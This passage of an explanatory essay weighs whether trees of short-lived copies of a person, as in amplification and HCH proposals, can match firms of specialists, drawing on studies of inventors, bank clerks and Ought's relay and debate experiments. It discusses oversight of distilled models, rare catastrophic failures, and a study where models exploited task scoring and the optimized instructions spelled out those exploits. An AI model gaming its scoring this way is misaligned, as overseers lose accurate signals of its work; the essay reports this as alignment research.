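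The two groups had similar paths until the death and then gradually diverged. Eight years later, the survivors were earning about $7,000 a year, or 4 percent, less than they otherwise would have. Their output of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, was 15 percent lower.

Other inventors at the same firm suffered no such loss. They became slightly more likely to have a job and produced slightly more patents, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and resources. The surviving partner's loss also persisted when one partner worked at a university and the other at a private company, so it wasn't mainly caused by losing knowledge of a shared workplace.

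Most of the loss came from inventions the pair could no longer make together. Survivors applied for about 9 percent fewer patents on average in the years after the death. When Jaravel and colleagues excluded patents that named the dead partner, the drop was about 3 percent.

Survivors with many similar inventors nearby found new co-inventors faster but lost just as much, which suggests that the value of a partnership doesn't come from finding somebody compatible. Each additional year since the pair's first joint patent added about $980 to the survivor's annual loss. The average loss was about $3,900 a year over the whole period after the death, so four more years of partnership roughly doubled it.

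Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners get better at working together over the course of several projects. Fourteen inventors they interviewed in Silicon Valley also described good working relationships as hard to build and long-lasting. This gain from practice is unusual because neither partner can use all of it with someone else. Copies of H would start out knowing how their colleagues think but wouldn't have years to improve on that.

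The evidence about practice is weaker than the evidence about the overall loss. The date when two inventors began to work together isn't close to random, as a death may be, so pairs who started early may differ from pairs who started late. Jaravel and colleagues used the time since the first joint patent, rather than the time until the last one, so that good partnerships wouldn't look longer just because they continued. They still don't treat this part of their analysis as proof of cause and effect.

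A death removes the partner's knowledge and labor as well as the relationship. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the survivor would have done with an equally able stranger who had read all the pair's notes.

### Matching people to tasks

The same data provide some evidence about the gain from differences in talent. Jaravel and colleagues divided inventors into four groups by their earnings three years before the death. Survivors in the top group lost about $7,000 a year if their partner had also been in the top group, but had no measurable loss if the partner had been in the bottom group. Within each group of survivors, the estimated loss was largest when the partner had been a top earner.

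Partners aren't interchangeable, and an able one is harder to replace. But earnings reflect seniority as well as ability, and a senior partner may also have contributed contacts or funding. The estimates for individual pairings are also very imprecise.

However, finding the best match isn't always worth the effort. In *Team Formation and Performance*, Agha, Ericson and colleagues studied which specialists primary care doctors send their patients to. Doctors with a long list of specialists can choose the one who best suits each patient, but they get to know each specialist less well. Patients of doctors with short lists had lower healthcare costs with no discernible loss of quality, whether they had commercial insurance or Medicare.

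This suggests that specialists coordinate less well when they rarely work together, and that the extra cost can outweigh the benefit of more choice. It is evidence against using too many different specialists, but not against using specialists at all, since even the doctors with short lists sent heart patients to cardiologists.

### Inventors who need more and more training

Specialization also saves people from learning everything. Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that this matters more as science advances, because each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can either study longer, which leaves less time to invent, or learn a narrower field and rely on partners for the rest.

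Suppose an inventor has a 40-year career and needs five of those years to learn a field. If the amount to learn doubles, the inventor can study for ten years and have 30 left for work. Or the inventor can learn half the field in five years, have 35 left, and find a partner who knows the other half. This saves each of them five years of study, but they now have to combine what they know.

In the 2005 version of the paper, Jones derived six predictions from this argument and found that data on individual inventors were consistent with all of them. The argument can also explain why doctorates have been getting longer and why academics collaborate more. It implies that each inventor can do less alone, so economic growth may suffer even if the number of inventors increases.

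Other data show how far specialization has gone. Jaravel and colleagues report that inventors working alone account for only about 35 percent of the patents in their data, and that the number of inventors per patent has been growing. The heart surgeons in Pennsylvania typically trained for up to seven more years after four years of medical school.

The alchemist's problem, in which study takes up more and more of each life, therefore seems to be real. Inventors deal with it partly by dividing up knowledge, but each part still takes years to learn.

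Jones relies on trends over time, which may have several causes. Doctorates might also get longer because academic jobs are scarce, and teams might grow because communication has become cheaper. Even if the model fits the trends well, that doesn't show how much of each trend comes from the burden of knowledge.

### When variety beats repetition

Adam Smith expected people to get faster by repeating one operation. Staats and Gino (2012) tested this in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, using two and a half years of records from Shinsei Bank in Japan. The bank had split the processing of home loan applications into stages, and they studied 17 of these, such as entering data from one part of a form or requesting a credit report. A computer assigned the tasks, which took less than three minutes on average. The study covered 111 workers and 598,393 completed tasks.

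Within a single day, workers were faster when they repeated the same task. Staats and Gino estimated that someone who did one task all day would complete the hundredth one 3.7 percent faster than average, compared with 2.3 percent faster for someone who had divided the day equally among four tasks.

Over a longer period, the result reversed. Staats and Gino estimated that after 10,000 tasks, workers who had varied their work would be 23 percent faster than those who had specialized. The benefit of repeating one task was larger at first but faded sooner. They therefore recommend keeping workers on one task within a day and changing the task from day to day.

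Work in this study varied mainly because the computer moved people to whichever stage had a backlog. Managers told Staats and Gino that they didn't reserve varied work for their best people, and in the data no group of workers consistently received more variety than the others. Selection is therefore a less likely explanation here than for the analysts. But both comparisons are projections from a statistical model, so the 23 percent isn't a measured difference between two groups of workers.

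The completion times don't show whether variety taught people something useful or just kept them from getting bored. The difference matters because a short-lived copy wouldn't need relief from boredom, but it would miss the tricks that people carry from one task to another. Part of the improvement came from getting better at switching between tasks, which also took practice.

The result is evidence against narrow specialists but not for untrained generalists, because the people with varied work had done just as many tasks as the specialists, spread over more kinds.

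Gino later faced allegations of data fraud, which Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* discusses, so the origin of the bank data also matters. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her collaborators who had handled the data in each joint paper, lists the bank study as one that Gino did not run, but it publishes the collaborators' answers without checking them.

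More skilled work seems to favor specialists more clearly. *A Matter of Balance* covers 88 people who completed 5,711 maintenance tasks for an offshore software support service. Specialization made them more productive, while too much variety could hold them back. According to Staats and Gino, fixing a software bug took two and a half days on average in such studies. A worker who had to learn an unfamiliar program therefore had much more to catch up on than a bank clerk who switched to a different form.

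A narrower job can also improve performance without making anyone more skilled. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the goods and take the payment. Cashiers who scanned faster then took longer over the payment, as if their effort were limited. The researchers rotated the same cashiers between this job and a more specialized one, so the results can't be explained by better cashiers choosing the specialized job. The results supported the hypothesis that people put more effort into one task when automation takes over another. This effect gives human specialists no advantage over copies of a reasoner, because the copies don't tire.

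Huckman and Pisano mention studies, including one of professional basketball teams, in which groups performed better as their members spent more time together, up to a point. After that, more time together went with worse performance.

### Specialists compared with other specialists

The effects in these studies are moderate, ranging from a few percent of an inventor's earnings to about a fifth of a patient's odds of dying. They don't measure the full value of specialization, because the workers studied were already specialists. Huckman and Pisano compared Pennsylvania surgeons who had recently operated often at a hospital with surgeons who had operated there less. All of them had trained for years, and the study didn't compare them with intelligent people who had no surgical training. Similarly, Jaravel and colleagues studied people who already held patents, and Groysberg and his co-authors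 studied analysts who were already stars.

The studies therefore measure how much very experienced people gain from a little more experience, or from experience in the right place. The objection to amplification is mostly about people with no experience. The first few years of training may be much more valuable than another quarter at the same hospital, but these studies don't measure that difference.

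These studies also compare people who have roughly the same amount of time. An analyst who joins a new bank can't send a thousand copies to read every old report, interview every colleague and write up what they learn before the first day of work. Experience improves what a person can do in a given number of hours, which supports the weak form of the objection, about the resources needed. But it is little evidence for or against the strong form, because a generalist with enough extra hours might do as well as the specialist, and no generalist in these studies had unlimited copies.

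A direct test would use work that people can do entirely with documents, such as the analysts' reports. It would compare analysts who have spent years at the firm with many equally able newcomers who have the same files but can work only in short sessions and communicate only through notes. Researchers could then add newcomers until their reports were as good as the analysts', or until adding more no longer helped.

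## Do firms overstate or understate what a tree can do, and can a tree be given specialists?

Without such a test, people who argue about amplification have mostly relied on their own experience of firms. John Wentworth did so in a 2022 post against problem factorization, which means solving problems by splitting them into small tasks for separate workers. He calls the post an uncharitable rant and writes that his considered opinions are usually kinder. When a commenter objected that such rants are deliberately one-sided, Wentworth agreed but thought it was still worth stating his intuitions openly. Another critic, Wei Dai, is skeptical of HCH but didn't think the failings of firms were a good reason to reject it.

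### Well-meaning people who still can't coordinate

Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He accepts that some work, such as assembly-line production, divides well. But a tree working on a hard research problem can fail because of one subproblem that nobody can split without missing something crucial. Supporters of HCH reply that the copies, unlike bureaucrats, would all be trying to help, but Wentworth answers that most bureaucrats are trying to help too.

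His *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* (2020) collects coordination failures among people who wanted to cooperate. At a car dealership, the salespeople don't know which cars the marketing department has advertised when customers call. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer who needed the marines had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg. Wentworth also points to the high pay of managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers, who mainly get other people to work together. Those who solve more complicated coordination problems tend to earn more.

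The pay is good evidence that coordination is scarce among people, but copies may not need as much of it. In an earlier post with many of the same examples, *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* (2019), Wentworth attributes coordination failures mainly to people not knowing whom to talk to, having no way to reach them, or using different language. Copies of H share a vocabulary, and each can reach the copy that asked it a question and the copies it asks in turn. Some of the failures Wentworth describes result from specialization itself. For example, econometricians could help biologists analyze data, but the two groups rarely talk and have different names for the same things. Copies would still have trouble when two of them have read different things and neither knows that the other's reading matters.

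A commenter on the earlier post thought that conflicting aims and distrust cause many of the information problems. Wentworth replied that most coordination problems would disappear if the right two or three people spent a full day talking in a room. If so, the session limit matters a great deal, because copies could have that conversation if they each had a day but not if they had only fifteen minutes.

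### The lawyer, the owner and the laser

Wentworth's clearest example responds to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's proposal for "sandwiching" experiments, in which people who lack expertise in a field work with a model that has it and try to do as well as a human expert. Wentworth thinks ordinary business already shows how this will turn out. When a business owner needs a contract, the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what the business wants. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract than the two could together. He had seen this himself with software, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer and an engineer working together. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve this problem, and he doesn't think they have found a general solution.

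This example counts against firms at least as much as against trees. The contract is worse because two people each hold half of the knowledge, and firms of specialists divide knowledge like this on purpose. Someone building a tree who finds one person with both kinds of knowledge can copy that person as often as necessary. But if H knows no law, the tree is worse off than the owner, who can hire a lawyer.

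Another commenter objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, and that startups sold for more than $100 million nearly all have more than 100 employees. Wentworth thought that success usually leads a firm to hire, rather than the other way around, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He added that a group of 100 can match any one person by letting one member do the whole job. A tree can't do this, because each copy can do only a small part of the job.

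Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked on many engineering teams, gave the most specific evidence. He grants that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others do. He often sketched algorithms and read the specifications of lasers and chips, although he wasn't the best person for any of these tasks. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser was a different algorithm, and somebody had to know about both to see it. He is sure that a project would collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten, because none of them would understand it well enough to do their part.

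Byrnes's experience supports using longer sessions more than it supports using specialists. The person who found the solution was useful because he knew enough about every part, and a generalist with time to learn could do the same.

### What copies don't have to pay for

Rohin Shah thinks a tree differs from a bureaucracy in several ways that should make it work better. To him, typical bureaucrats don't seem to share their organization's goals, whereas an AI system could just be trying to do its task. Even if the copies had ordinary human desires, they would have less office politics because they are identical. Wentworth asked why a model trained to imitate people wouldn't also imitate how they behave in organizations, including their tendency to play down evidence against their own answers without meaning to.

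He also argued that a tree can favor persuasive messages over correct ones even if every copy has good intentions. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is catchy, the next copy may pass it up, whether or not it is correct. In a tree of a billion sessions, an error that occurs once in a million sessions occurs about a thousand times, and the most persuasive versions get furthest. Shah agreed that this could be a major problem but knew of no good real-world evidence that it makes teams useless. Wentworth was more hopeful about copies that can run experiments, since they could test what they hear.

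The second advantage Shah names is that a builder only has to develop a way of working once. If a firm gives 10,000 employees an hour of training, it uses 10,000 hours. A builder could spend those hours refining one set of instructions and then use it for every copy. Wentworth accepted this but replied that if trees depend on such procedures, the people who propose trees should say so and should be testing the procedures on people now. Ought had run a relay experiment in which people took turns working on a problem for a few minutes each. It had gone badly, although Shah suspected that a better procedure would have helped.

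Shah also expects size to help. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a bureaucracy of 2<sup>100</sup> agents, or more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Wentworth replied that larger bureaucracies seem to have worse problems. This trend might reverse at some enormous size, but he saw no particular reason to expect it.

Dai argued that copies have no rival interests and that their labor is practically free, so a tree can always add coordinators, even though a firm has to economize on them. Wentworth argued that even people with common goals need something like prices. He also argued that if extra coordinators were very useful, firms would presumably spend most of their money on them, which they don't. But he acknowledged that this inference might fail, because managers do most of the coordinating and also decide whom to hire, and they may avoid hiring people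 who would compete with them for influence.

Wentworth and Shah disagree less about small teams. Shah expects a group of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone, as long as the copies have time to get used to a procedure and improve it. Wentworth expects a small team of his own copies to do far better than one, and thinks having more copies available would be fine mainly because the team wouldn't use very many. But he doesn't much trust such predictions. Most people probably believe that an organization of their own copies would work better than existing ones, and he thinks most of them are wrong.

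### Which way the comparison goes

Firms are therefore a misleading guide to trees in both directions:

| Gains that firms have and trees lack | Costs that firms bear and trees mostly avoid |
|---|---|
| Skill from years of practice | Rivalry over credit, pay and influence |
| Facts that people pick up on the job | Teaching the procedures to every new worker |
| A choice of whom to give each task | Jargon and equipment that don't match |
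| People who come to know a whole project | Wages that limit the size of a team |

Both have to divide problems, and Wentworth thinks people are generally bad at finding good divisions that nobody has found before.

A rough calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Let s be a specialist's output per hour, where an equally able newcomer's is 1. Suppose a firm loses a share p of its time to the costs in the right-hand column, and a share q to dividing the work, explaining it and putting the results together. A tree has only costs of the latter kind, including time spent catching up, and loses a share u to them. An hour then produces

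firm: s(1 − p − q)

tree: 1 − u.

If specialists are three times as productive as newcomers and the firm loses 20 percent of its time to p and 30 percent to q, an hour in the firm produces as much as 1.5 hours of a newcomer's work. An hour in the tree can't produce more than 1, so the firm's record overstates what the tree can do. If specialists are only 1.5 times as productive and the firm loses 40 percent to p and 20 percent to q, an hour in the firm produces 0.6. The firm's record then understates what the tree can do, provided the tree loses less than 40 percent of its time.

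Nobody has measured all of these quantities for the same work. The studies of surgeons and inventors don't provide a value for s, because they compared specialists with other specialists. Still, a tree is probably better suited than a firm to a job like checking 3,000 contracts for a certain clause, where H already has the skill and a firm's main difficulty is finding and managing enough lawyers. Work like designing Byrnes's instruments probably suits a firm better, because people need weeks to understand how the parts affect each other.

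The tree can lose this comparison and still do the job if enough hours are available. A commenter who debated HCH with Wentworth argued that the failings of bureaucracies show at most that HCH would be inefficient. On this view, HCH could devote more than 99 percent of its effort to having separate teams try different approaches and criticize each other, and still finish, though it would take a hundred times as many hours.

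That works only if u stays below 1 as the tree grows. Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, a team would need a million members to work a thousand times as fast as one person. Shah's 2<sup>100</sup> agents would also work about 10<sup>15</sup> times as fast as one, but the largest team the commenter described had about 60 people. Adding copies achieves nothing if they only give the others more to read.

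### Experts at the nodes

A builder might also try to add the missing gains from specialization to the tree, since the method doesn't require H to be one person. The commenter who defended inefficient trees imagined H as a hand-picked team with good tools and plenty of data, and another participant suggested using different people at different levels.

Using a team of ten as H takes ten times as much labor for each training example, and most of its members would have little to contribute to any one question. Sending tax questions to a model of a tax lawyer and geometry questions to a model of a geometer takes less labor. This restores the gain from matching people to tasks, along with the skill each person had before the builder recruited them, and copies don't have to study tax law afresh for every question. It doesn't help with skills that no living person has, as in Christiano's textbook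 case.

The safety argument starts with a person whose judgment and intentions the builders have reason to trust. If they use twenty specialists, they need to trust all twenty. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of working against the project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 0.18,

or 18 percent. Specialists with different aims may also bring back the rivalry that Shah and Dai counted on avoiding.

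Even honest specialists can be wrong, and the copy that asked the question often can't tell. Wentworth argues that someone without the background to tell real expertise from prestigious fakery probably can't tell who could judge it for them either. He thinks no amount of delegation fixes this, which would make it a case of the strong form of the objection. The commenter replied that a careful H could use many teams and have them check each other for misunderstandings. This helps if some teams reason well and H can follow their arguments, but there may be no argument to follow if the answer depends on what a radiologist sees at a glance.

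Another proposal in the replies to Wentworth is to leave the model of H unchanged and train a second model for specialized roles. A copy of H starts each task and chooses which specialists to call. Questions too strange for H to handle reliably go only to the specialists, and H judges their answers. The builders trust the model of H and check the second model, but H still has to judge work it couldn't do itself.

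### Copies that stay

A copy that ran a plant for a year could learn which machine runs hot, as an operator does. Two copies that worked together for several years might develop the kind of partnership that inventors in Jaravel and colleagues' study lost when a co-inventor died. Of all the changes, persistence therefore restores the most missing gains, including practice, local knowledge and the benefit of learning things only once.

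How much it restores depends on what persists between sessions. If each session starts fresh with the notes of earlier ones, the tree keeps whatever the copies put into words. If the same copy continues, the tree also keeps tacit knowledge. Notes are safer because an overseer can read everything that passes from one session to the next, as long as there are few enough notes to read. A continuing copy can carry habits and conclusions it never wrote down.

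The session limit is justified by making training examples easy to produce and oversight easier. Long-lived copies give up both advantages, so developers would have to trust the model in situations that its training never covered. A commenter noted that long reflection would seem to require the copies to change significantly, and learning a trade changes people too. Developers would want a copy's skills to change but not its intentions.

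Wentworth also thinks that selection works more like it does in ordinary firms if a tree can call on the same copy repeatedly. For example, copies whose reports please their readers might get more work, even if nobody is trying to please anyone.

### Practice through training

Distillation already gives the copies something like practice. Suppose 1,000 copies work for half an hour each to decide whether a clause in a contract is unusual. After training on enough examples like this, the model may answer such questions in one step, so a copy in the next round can do in a moment what used to take 500 hours. Chess players learn in a similar way when they come to see at once the threats they used to work out move by move.

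One commenter described how a tree could use this deliberately. The model answers familiar questions immediately and splits only unfamiliar ones. Their answers then become new training examples, so more questions become familiar over time. On this view, it matters less if the first copies make a poor bureaucracy, as long as each round improves on the last.

This restores the speed of practiced skill, and every copy can use the result without repeating the learning. But training alone won't supply facts that the tree didn't have. If the tree translated badly because it lacked knowledge of French, the trained model would translate quickly but still badly.

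It also weakens the part of the safety argument that relies on visible reasoning. A reviewer can follow a tree's answer down through its subanswers, but can't do so when the trained model gives the answer in one step. Developers can test a sample of answers, but rare failures may not show up in it. A commenter on a related proposal by Christiano considered a model that learns from N answers and later gives 10N more, and that produces a catastrophic answer with a probability of 1 in 10N each time. The chance that it gets through training without one is about

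(1 − 1/(10N))<sup>N</sup> ≈ 0.90.

The chance of at least one catastrophe in later use is about 63 percent. Christiano agreed that such training guarantees only good average quality. To deal with very rare failures, he thought developers would need something else, such as a broader form of adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model fail.

### Writing down what experience would teach

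The proposal under discussion there was "learning the prior", which Christiano described in 2020. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Ordinary training finds whatever pattern a neural network picks up most easily, and this may not be what a sensible person would conclude from the same examples. Christiano wants to search for a document, Z, that tells people what they need to know to make good predictions. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

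log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the document. For the second, people assume the document is true and predict the answer to each case x, and the term adds up the probability they give to the correct answer y across all the examples. Nobody has to study all the data, because each person uses the document to judge one case at a time. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so the search can test far more documents than people could read.

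In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the labeled photographs stand on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". The document could contain that rule too, but people find it much less plausible than a description of a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

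How much this helps depends on the data. With 100 huskies, if the snow rule gives every correct label a probability of 1 and the description gives it 0.99, the snow rule fits better by a factor of 2.7. If people find the description a thousand times as plausible, it wins easily. With 1,000 huskies, however, the snow rule fits better by a factor of about 23,000 and wins. So people's judgments of plausibility can decide between rules that fit about equally well, but they can't make up for a large set of misleading examples.

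The document would do for a tree what the alchemist's editors did for others when they rewrote the textbooks so that people could learn faster. The system runs the search once, and every copy can then use what was learned from the data. The document may be far too long to read, perhaps trillions of words, so Christiano suggests that a trained model could produce any part of it on request, and that copies of H could each consult small parts.

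He didn't expect the basic version, in which a person reads a few pages, to produce forecasts as good as those of someone who had spent years practicing on the same data. He hoped amplification would help by letting people use a much larger document. Barnes adds that explaining how to recognize a breed is probably much harder than teaching someone with examples, and that looking for features one by one may not be competitive with unconscious pattern recognition. Searching for a good text may also be much harder than training a network directly, because it is harder to work out which small changes to the words would improve the text than which small changes to the weights would improve a network.

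A smaller, related method works in practice. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, one language model is given another's answers and their scores and proposes better instructions, and the procedure keeps the best ones. The tasks had scoring that the model could exploit. The resulting instructions described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages made the model behave better without losing its legitimate gains. This is an advantage over training that changes only a network's weights, because nobody can just read what a model has learned from such training. But the instructions also picked up distracting and unhelpful material that made them harder to read, and they were far shorter than the library Christiano has in mind.

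The longer the document, the more the safety argument depends on judgments about text that nobody has read in full. A search for passages that people find plausible may also find passages that persuade them of something false. One critic pointed out that people need science mainly because they are bad at judging the plausibility of even fairly simple claims, and that it is unclear how anyone could judge a large set of claims that affect each other.

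Barnes suggests handling knowledge that doesn't fit into words by using a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect. A blind worker who had to identify dogs from text alone would need to calculate with individual pixels. With a network that detects floppy ears and fluffy coats, the worker could reason about those features instead. This restores more of a specialist's tacit skill, but the copies then depend on parts they can't inspect, and the notes may be wrong. For example, a note could mislabel a snow detector as a husky detector and still fit the training photographs perfectly. People can catch that mistake because they know that snow doesn't make a dog a husky, but they have no comparable sense of what to expect inside a network that predicts how proteins fold.

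## Experiments with people: relays, question trees and crowds

All these proposals add something to a basic tree, and researchers can test that tree on people. They give a group a hard task, allow each member a few minutes or a few lines of text, and see how far the group gets. Ought tried this with programming problems and reading questions. Researchers who study crowd work, in which strangers do paid tasks online, tried it with articles and software. The workers differed in ability and most had little practice at the method, so some of their failures may not apply to identical copies that follow a well-tested procedure.

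### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers work in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared notes document and code editor, then handed them to someone new to the problem. The relay ended when a player got the right answer.

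The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and worked for about 48 hours in total. They solved four of the 25 problems that had chains of more than five players. Ought estimated that one player working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem.

The volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, which is about as long as one person would have needed without handovers. They solved only a tenth of the problems, so the relay was probably slower than working alone, but most chains stopped too early to show how much slower. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and his co-author Owain Evans warned that they had not rigorously compared the relay with solo work. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at this kind of problem.

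The players were inexperienced. In an early report, Ought counted 281 turns by 98 players, an average of about three each, and a small group did much of the work. Ought found that people needed several turns to learn to leave the problem in better shape for the next player instead of getting as far as possible themselves. Some players also couldn't have solved the problems alone, so it is harder to blame the relay when a chain failed.

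The chains' results varied widely. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built on each other's work and found the answer in three attempts. On another, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only a hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. Their program tracked which digits a number already contained, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as missing. The bug was still there when the last player finished. By then there was so much code that ten minutes was very little time to find it.

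One player compared the relay to returning to his own project after a break and having to work everything out again because his notes were poor. He sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases he needed all ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime, which he could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

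John Wentworth, whose case against splitting up problems relies partly on this experiment, heard a bleaker account from another participant. The participant said players spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until one person, supposedly usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth recalled that turns lasted five minutes, but he wasn't sure. He thought the story basically matched Ought's write-up, but the write-up includes chains like Prize Strings in which progress did accumulate.

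If one player did rescue several chains, the relay depended more on that player's talent than on its method. A tree of copies of that player would have solved those problems in one session, but copies of anyone else might not have solved them.

### What Shah predicted

Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone to solve one of the harder Project Euler problems. That would be over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. His intuition was that no relay would ever solve it unless one of the players was an expert who could do it in under ten minutes. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, although the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer. He added that his intuition left out the clever strategies players might develop, but he expected these to take a long time.

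Wentworth congratulated Shah on a correct prediction. The relay did mostly fail, and the lone solver in the participant's story behaved much like Shah's fifth player. But the experiment couldn't test the factor of 50, because the longest chain had 41 turns and Shah thought a hard problem would need 1,500.

Looking back, Shah said he would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per player, even on somewhat harder problems. The player's account suggests why. If reading the problem and the notes takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for work, and a 30-minute turn leaves 22.

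The relay seems to have failed mainly because turns were short and handovers were poor, and lack of practice made the handovers worse. Identical copies of a good programmer would avoid the differences in skill. With a practiced procedure, they could also follow the players' advice, collected by Ought, to spend part of each turn preparing the next one, keep a list of tasks, and write a test for each piece of the program. A test of the digit-tracking code would probably have exposed the bug long before the 41st player. But each copy would need as long as the original person to read a ten-page document, and the copies would probably all tend to miss the same bugs.

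Better notes can also do harm. Goldhaber and Evans cite research in which people passed on advice about using a tool. When they added theories of why it worked, the next person sometimes did worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged experimenting.

### Questions split into trees

In the relay, players could organize the work however they liked. Ought's other project at the time, Mosaic, was closer to an amplification tree. A participant saw one question in a workspace, could pass subquestions to others, and wrote an answer for whoever had asked. Over two months, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, many of them from AI research organizations. In all but one session they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

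A person working alone takes five to ten minutes to answer such a question, while the tree needed at least one to two hours of work, six to 24 times as long. The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried, but Ought thought this was mostly because the hour ran out, and was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. The participants could presumably have answered the questions alone, so the extra time came entirely from dividing the work.

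Part of that difficulty came from the time limit. Having only ninety seconds made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. Participants also lacked agreed habits, such as whether to use all the time assigned to a subquestion or give some of it back. Someone building a tree of identical copies could set these habits once for all of them, and the copies wouldn't panic. But they would still have to write each subquestion so that a copy that hadn't seen the passage could answer it.

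These trees were also much smaller than the ones supporters of amplification have in mind. Ought's *Factored Cognition* imagines a person with fifteen minutes who can hand tasks to 100 copies, each of whom can call on 100 more. Those two levels alone bring the total to 10,101 sessions, or about 2,500 hours, more than 50 times the labor in the whole relay experiment. One commenter on Ought's work added that Ought chose tasks because success would support a case for safety, rather than because failure would refute factored cognition. The small experiments are therefore better evidence about why handovers fail than about what a large tree could do.

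### From answering questions to checking experts

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree if participants had to build the answer themselves. From March 2019, Ought therefore had them divide up the work of checking answers that somebody else had written, trying to supervise specialists instead of replacing them. Ought also reasoned that if experts can already answer a question well, it makes sense to use their ability instead of rebuilding it out of small steps.

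In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two "experts" who had read all of it gave different answers, one honest and the other meant to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each pair of replies went to a new judge, who decided in the same way which reply was honest. Neither expert could misquote the review.

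Ought had hoped players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but they didn't. Many of their tactics worked only for this game, and Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to work on strategy full-time. One tree was still unfinished after more than two months, when 22 people had worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. To make the games end, Ought had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest.

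The missing expertise here was in dividing up questions, a skill that takes time to learn. This is a problem for a tree in which no copy lasts long enough to learn it. But a builder has to develop a procedure for dividing questions only once, so specialists could write it. That would concede much less to specialization than employing them at every node.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

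In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) simplified the game and measured the results. One person read a Roger Ebert film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and wrote a short argument for the claim. The simplest arguments were quotations from the review. In longer ones, quotations supported subclaims, which supported the main claim. Another reader added quotations that might undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

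The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the longer arguments, the group accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall, it judged about 69 percent of the claims correctly, compared with about 65 percent with the shorter arguments. Ought's results don't show whether the extra level made any real difference.

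These figures are the best the method could do, because Ought chose the passing score for each step after seeing the data. Under two other scoring rules, the longer arguments gave the right result less than 60 percent of the time. Ought's staff also wrote the arguments and picked claims that suited them.

The mistakes are more informative than the score. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations they were "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Anyone who read the whole review would have known they were adults, since one is a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and no short quotation contained enough of them. True claims had the same problem, because a critic may make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence.

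Wei Dai raised the same difficulty about a translator who sees only fragments, and here it arose with ordinary readers on one-page texts. The judges read English well, so they had the expertise they needed, but they lacked context. Copies of a single judge would lack context too, unless the tree gave them longer extracts or let them ask for more. Ought expected larger trees to help. It also wanted people to be able to object in their own words, because they can't use a quotation to point out that evidence is missing.

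Identical copies might be worse than a group of different people at noticing bad steps. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the most successful scoring rule in effect used the most skeptical judge. If each of four judges independently has a 60 percent chance of noticing a bad step, at least one will notice it 97 percent of the time, but four copies that all notice the same things will still catch it only 60 percent of the time. A builder would have to make the copies differ, perhaps by telling each to look for a different kind of flaw.

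### Articles by strangers

Crowd workers doing short tasks have together produced much larger pieces of work. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the most common payment in early 2010 was three cents. In 2011 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described CrowdForge, a system that used these workers for longer projects. One worker divides the job, others each do a piece, and another group combines the pieces.

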